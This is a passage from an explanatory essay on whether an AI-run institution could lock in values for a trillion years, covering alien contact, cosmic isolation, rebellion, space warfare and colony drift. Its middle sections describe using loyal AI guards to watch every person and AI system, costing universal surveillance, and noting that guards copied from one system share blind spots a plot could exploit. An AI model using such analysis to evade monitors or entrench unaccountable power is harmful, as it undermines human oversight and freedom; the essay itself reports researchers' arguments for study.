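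In his reply, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that few hard steps or short planet lifetimes would also solve the puzzle, but objected that Cook's starting assumptions already favoured both. For example, Cook's middle estimate for the longest time a planet can stay habitable was about 10 billion years, while Hanson put the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion. The dispute depends largely on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, which astronomers do not know, so the chance that a trillion-year order meets aliens could be small or close to 100%. "AGI and Lock-in" leaves aliens out of its trillion-year estimate.

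The model also assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread with only faint visible effects, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence than the model implies. Ord describes how a patient civilization could hide deliberately, by delaying any conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer reach other civilizations in time. Those civilizations would notice nothing until the expansion reached their own galaxies.

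Even a visible alien civilization would give less warning than its distance suggests. If it starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, its ships arrive about 110 million years after its first light, ignoring the expansion of space. At 99% of the speed of light, the gap is about 10 million years. Those are long times by human standards, but an institution that began expanding only when it saw the aliens would have lost most of the territory it might have claimed.

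### The Era of Isolation

The accelerating expansion of space will eventually protect whatever is left from threats in other groups of galaxies. Gravity binds the Milky Way to a small group of neighbouring galaxies, the Local Group, but the distances between such groups keep growing. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, light leaving the Local Group will never reach even the nearest other group, and he calls the period after that the Era of Isolation. He cites two earlier estimates of when it begins, 100 and 175 billion years. Since nothing travels faster than light, no alien fleet, computer virus or vacuum collapse could then cross from one group to another.

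For an order meant to last a trillion years, about 85% of that time would come after the galaxy groups separate. The risk from aliens is very low over the next few million years, may be high for many billions of years after that, and drops to zero once the groups separate, provided that no aliens have already settled in the Local Group. If Hanson's estimate is right, aliens would arrive long before isolation could keep them out. Isolation would then protect only an order that had already survived the encounter or made a stable peace.

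The protection also depends on dark energy. Ord finds that groups still become isolated in roughly the same way if w is constant and between −1 and −1/3. If w rises above −1/3, expansion no longer accelerates and light can eventually cross any distance. If such a universe were infinite, a civilization would eventually meet others, however rare they were. The DESI results suggest that dark energy may be weakening. That would make a Big Rip less likely, but if dark energy weakened enough, the Era of Isolation would never begin.

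| Threat | Timescale | The authors' answer | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes | Any century, but serious over a million years | Machines do not catch diseases, can run without sunlight and can deflect asteroids | Energy supplies and factories are ready in advance, and people are protected if the values require it |
| The ageing Sun | 1 to 2 billion years for complex life, 7 to 8 billion for the planet | Move to other stars | Interstellar travel comes before any halt to technology |
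| Alien civilizations | Perhaps 200 million years to 150 billion years | First contact is probably billions of years away, and the result depends on the offence-defence balance | Aliens are rare or defence is easier than attack, and dark energy eventually isolates the Local Group |
| Big Rip or vacuum collapse | Unknown | Standard cosmology predicts no such event | Dark energy stays constant, and nobody triggers a collapse |
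| End of usable energy | 100 trillion years for starlight, far longer for other sources | Accept it as an ultimate limit | The order aims to last trillions of years, not forever |

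## Could rival powers, rebels or breakaway colonies overthrow it?

Strikes and mutinies work because rulers need the people who stop obeying. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would not need anyone outside its ranks. Its stably aligned AI systems could command the army, gather intelligence, run the power stations and make every essential product. Humans already provide these goods and services on a large scale, so AGI could too. Governing the whole world would take a lot of administration, but China already governs close to a fifth of the world's people.

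People could not bring the institution down just by refusing to cooperate. They would have to do something harmful, and the institution could watch for that. In principle, it could replace the entire population with loyal AI systems, though "AGI and Lock-in" calls this "wildly beyond the requirements for stability". It could instead assign one loyal AI system to watch each person, and one to watch each AI system of doubtful loyalty. For humans, this would work at least as well as constant observation by a loyal human guard. AI systems are harder to watch, because a very capable one might do things that its guard doesn't understand. The institution might therefore need to keep the best AI for itself and ban anything better.

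The guards would sometimes make mistakes, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a serious plot takes many steps, any of which could expose it, and that the institution would learn from each mistake it noticed. Suppose the guards miss any given step 10% of the time, independently. A ten-step plot would then escape notice once in 10 billion attempts. But if 10,000 groups tried every year, a million years would bring 10 billion attempts and about a 63% chance of at least one success. Reducing the miss rate to about 6% per step would lower that chance to about 1%. The calculation fails if the guards are copies of one system with a shared blind spot, because a plot that exploits the blind spot could pass all ten checks.

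Preventing revolutions need not leave the population powerless. If the founders built the institution to obey elections, people could still change it by voting.

### What would it cost to watch everyone?

In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, a type then widely used for AI, cost about $10 an hour. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that eight of these chips probably match or exceed the computation of a human brain. At that price, having an AI model that runs on eight chips watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people this way would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output at the time. There were also only enough chips to run a few million such models.

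The authors expected computation to become much cheaper, citing estimates that its price has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, computation that cost $10 in 2022 would cost between $1 and $5 in late 2026, which is still far too much for universal surveillance. The total cost of that surveillance would fall to 1% of the world's 2022 output about 11 years after 2022 at the faster rate and 37 years after at the slower one. AGI could shorten the wait by speeding up research and making the world richer. Even for an institution meant to last a million years, a wait of a few decades could matter a great deal if it has just taken power.

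Surveillance might also become unnecessary. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. With enough technology, parents or governments might choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator certain that every citizen was loyal by design would have no reason to spy on them. But that certainty would require a very reliable solution to value drift in the whole population as well as the institution's own staff.

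### What would the institution have to control?

Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, although they call this part of their argument more speculative. They say the institution would have to control military capability and escape into space, and might also have to control the spread of some ideas.

To match the institution's military strength, an opponent would need a lot of industry, which would be hard to hide. An opponent who only wanted to destroy the institution would have to destroy its copies all over the world. Preventing that might require extensive surveillance, but the authors point out that any civilization has to guard against weapons that destructive if it wants to survive, so the need for surveillance is not specific to lock-in.

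People who left for space without permission could build their own civilization and return as a threat. The institution would have to police every launch site until its own colonists controlled every accessible resource, at which point this danger would probably disappear.

Authoritarian governments censor ideas partly because their supporters might change sides. Stably aligned AI systems would not change sides, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see little need for censorship, with two possible exceptions. Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments. The institution might also rely on a type of AI that is stable but not the most capable, and would then have to stop anyone from developing a more capable one.

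Among military threats, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack that would do limited damage in a world of many separate governments might cause worldwide problems if there were one centre of power. Distant copies would offer little protection, because the same hack could disable them too. They propose preventing anyone from making computer viruses. But a hacker needs only a computer and expertise, which are easier to hide than a weapons factory, and could begin by attacking the surveillance system.

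As with hardware faults, the institution could vary its systems and keep some copies offline. It could also require mathematical proofs that its most important programs behave as specified. But different AI designs might interpret the founders' values differently, and offline copies are useful only if someone loyal still controls the machines that would run them. A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. An institution that stopped changing its software could keep finding flaws without adding new ones, so the danger is probably greatest in the early years, while the institution is still building its systems.

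### Could one power become dominant and stay so?

These defences all assume that the institution is already dominant. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that assumption in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortal AI systems would not necessarily take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many of them competing with one another. He also argues that immortality would not keep their values stable, because firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and yet often change their values, and software gradually stops working if nobody maintains it. Hanson thinks MacAskill's prediction depends on a sudden leap in which one AI system outgrows everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

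The decline of firms and nations is weak evidence that an AI-run institution couldn't last, for the same reasons that the fall of past regimes is. Software usually fails because the systems around it change, and a dominant institution could control those systems. Hanson's doubt about the takeover is harder to answer, but it is more about whether a takeover is likely than whether it is possible. He warns against MacAskill's proposals for limiting competition while humanity reflects on its values, because a central power strong enough to do that might freeze those values. That worry makes sense only if he thinks such a power might last.

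Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also sees competition as the main obstacle to lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he lists much the same causes of past instability as "AGI and Lock-in" and expects advanced technology to weaken most of them. He thinks technology is least likely to remove competition between societies, because governments made up of digital people could still attack or threaten one another.

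He suggests three ways in which military competition might nevertheless end:

- The first developer of advanced AI could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of scientific progress, and then consolidate power.
- The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit themselves, perhaps enforceably, to leave one another's territory alone.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

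Even continued competition could produce a predictable future. Karnofsky describes a galaxy filled with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings, because all others have lost out. This could count as a lock-in under the broad definition in "AGI and Lock-in", since few long-run outcomes would remain likely. But the surviving values would be largely the result of competition rather than the founders' wishes.

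Even a very large lead may not bring dominance. Forethought's podcast discusses why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could then shut its rivals out of space. They could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites.

MacAskill argues that a government could secure its power permanently in stages. If it is very likely to stay in power for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. The Forethought essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For the government to last indefinitely, the chance of failure must also shrink from one period to the next. If it stays at 5% per period, the government has about a 42% chance of surviving the 17 periods it takes to pass a million years, and a 15% chance of surviving the 37 it takes to pass a trillion.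 If it starts at 5% and halves with each period, the government has about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely.

### Could several powers be stable together?

In the forum discussion of "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden agreed that a multipolar world could prevent lock-in in practice. But he saw a "non-trivial" probability that such a world would become stable, either because all the relevant powers set up compromise institutions or because each power made itself stable and their dealings became predictable. He said a strong advantage for defence could be one reason for the second outcome. He added that the paper does not focus on arguing for either outcome.

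Two powers may both prefer a peaceful bargain to war, but neither can be sure that the other will honour it after becoming stronger. To solve this commitment problem, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the powers could jointly design AI systems that pursue the terms of the bargain and give those systems the military means to enforce it. MacAskill adds that each side would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were aligned with the treaty. In principle, both sides could do this by inspecting the systems' internal workings, but no one can yet read an AI system's goals reliably enough.

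Without a treaty, devoting resources to stability might put a power at a disadvantage. After Finnveden's petabyte calculation, trammell asked whether using 96% of storage for spare copies would weaken a civilization against its competitors. Finnveden thought it wouldn't if only a few crucial files needed 25 copies. For example, if those files made up 0.1% of the original data, protecting them would increase total storage by only 2.4%.

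He added that redundancy might even help a competitor. Cancer harms an animal because some of its cells stop working for the whole body, and random errors might similarly split a civilization into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could conquer. In that case, all serious competitors would want error correction, whether or not they cared about preserving their values. Trammell also wondered whether a single world power would accept some risk of value drift in return for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden thought most would not, unless they cared much less about the distant future or did not mind the most likely kinds of drift.

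Strong defences could stabilize the borders between powers. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until new weapons overcame them. But a defensive advantage could last once civilization had invented every important technology. Whoever settled a star system first could then keep it indefinitely, so the order would depend heavily on how people first divided up the stars.

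Recent work suggests that defenders would have the advantage in a war between galaxies. The researcher Beren Millidge considers three weapons that known physics would allow, including lasers and projectiles. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way would arrive without warning, but its operators would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, mobile targets could be almost anywhere. A projectile can adjust its course on the way, but at 90% of the speed of light, defenders could see its launch about 280,000 years before it arrived, and a small push could make it miss.

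Millidge thinks an invasion fleet has the worst prospects, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The ships must carry fuel to brake on arrival, and accelerating that fuel takes extra energy. Braking could take thousands of years, with the exhaust pointing towards the defenders. A magnetic sail would save fuel, but its drag would produce heat that the defenders could see.

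These advantages are much smaller between neighbouring colonies. A projectile that crosses ten light years at 90% of the speed of light arrives only about 13 months after the light from its launch. Planets also follow predictable orbits, so a colony is an easy target unless it has spread its people and machines among mobile habitats. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger for separate galaxies than for a rebellion within one.

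### Would distant colonies keep the same values?

Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution that only wanted to outlive Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems and communicate between them with a delay of a few years. If it spread across many galaxies, its most distant parts could no longer communicate. They think lock-in could survive even this, because each expedition could carry error-corrected values and AI systems that remain faithful to them. Two groups that met again after a long separation might pursue the same goals in different ways, but they could resolve their differences using procedures the founders had set in advance.

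In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that selection could change the colonists instead. In his model, a colony gathers resources at a star and then launches N ships towards other stars. If only one ship in A survives the journey, the colony produces N/A new colonies on average. While this number is above one at the frontier, colonists who leave earlier and launch fewer ships could still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of the rest. This continues until N/A falls to one and the frontier moves at the fastest speed that colonists can sustain. By then, those at the front would behave as if speed came before almost everything else, whatever the first settlers valued.

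Hanson reaches this result by assuming that the colonists' values vary or can change, that the colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars. "AGI and Lock-in" rejects the first assumption, because selection cannot favor some values over others if every colony has the same fixed values. Hanson (2008) himself writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

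Even a few breakaway colonies could matter. In a March 1998 email to Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If an institution settled 100 billion star systems, it would have a 99% chance of avoiding any breakaway only if each colony had less than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of ever breaking away. Breakaways would be most dangerous while unclaimed stars remained, because later they would have to conquer occupied systems. How much they could take would then depend on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

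The method of settlement also affects how much selection can do. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's model relies on short journeys, and so on many generations of colonies. Crossing 50,000 light years in ten-light-year steps takes 5,000 generations, while a direct flight takes one. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies within reach. If an institution sent them all out early, selection would have little time to work.

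In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman described the problem as a race between "Eudaimonians", who want to fill space with happy lives, and "Locusts", who care only about expanding. The Locusts win most of the territory only if the Eudaimonians' other aims slow them down significantly. A patient civilization could expand at full speed first and build its good society later, which would remove much of the Locusts' advantage.

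A breakaway colony could end a lock-in by destroying the civilization without conquering it. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that self-replicating weapons or an artificially triggered vacuum collapse could destroy a civilization spread across the galaxy. More colonies mean more independent groups that might cause such a disaster. With 100 billion such groups, a 99% chance of surviving a million years would require each group's yearly risk of causing one to be below 1 in 10 quintillion. One reader replied that superintelligent AI would probably govern any civilization before it reached other stars, and could stop such dangers from within. Stone agreed that this would help but thought that the first interstellar mission might leave before then.

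In 2025 Stone also believed that attackers would eventually defeat any defence. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone instead expects basic physics to favour defenders, though it's unclear by how much. This change matters less for vacuum collapse, against which no defence seems possible. Stone puts the chance that threats to a whole galaxy are real and could destroy its civilization at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

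Stone's proposed remedies resemble a dominant institution. One is a powerful enforcer that limits how many resources each civilization can own, although Stone worries that it could become corrupt, drift from its purpose or cause the disaster itself. Another is to send the same AI systems to every star so that all the colonies act alike. Fewer independent groups could then start a catastrophe, but a flaw in the shared design could affect every colony, however far apart they were.
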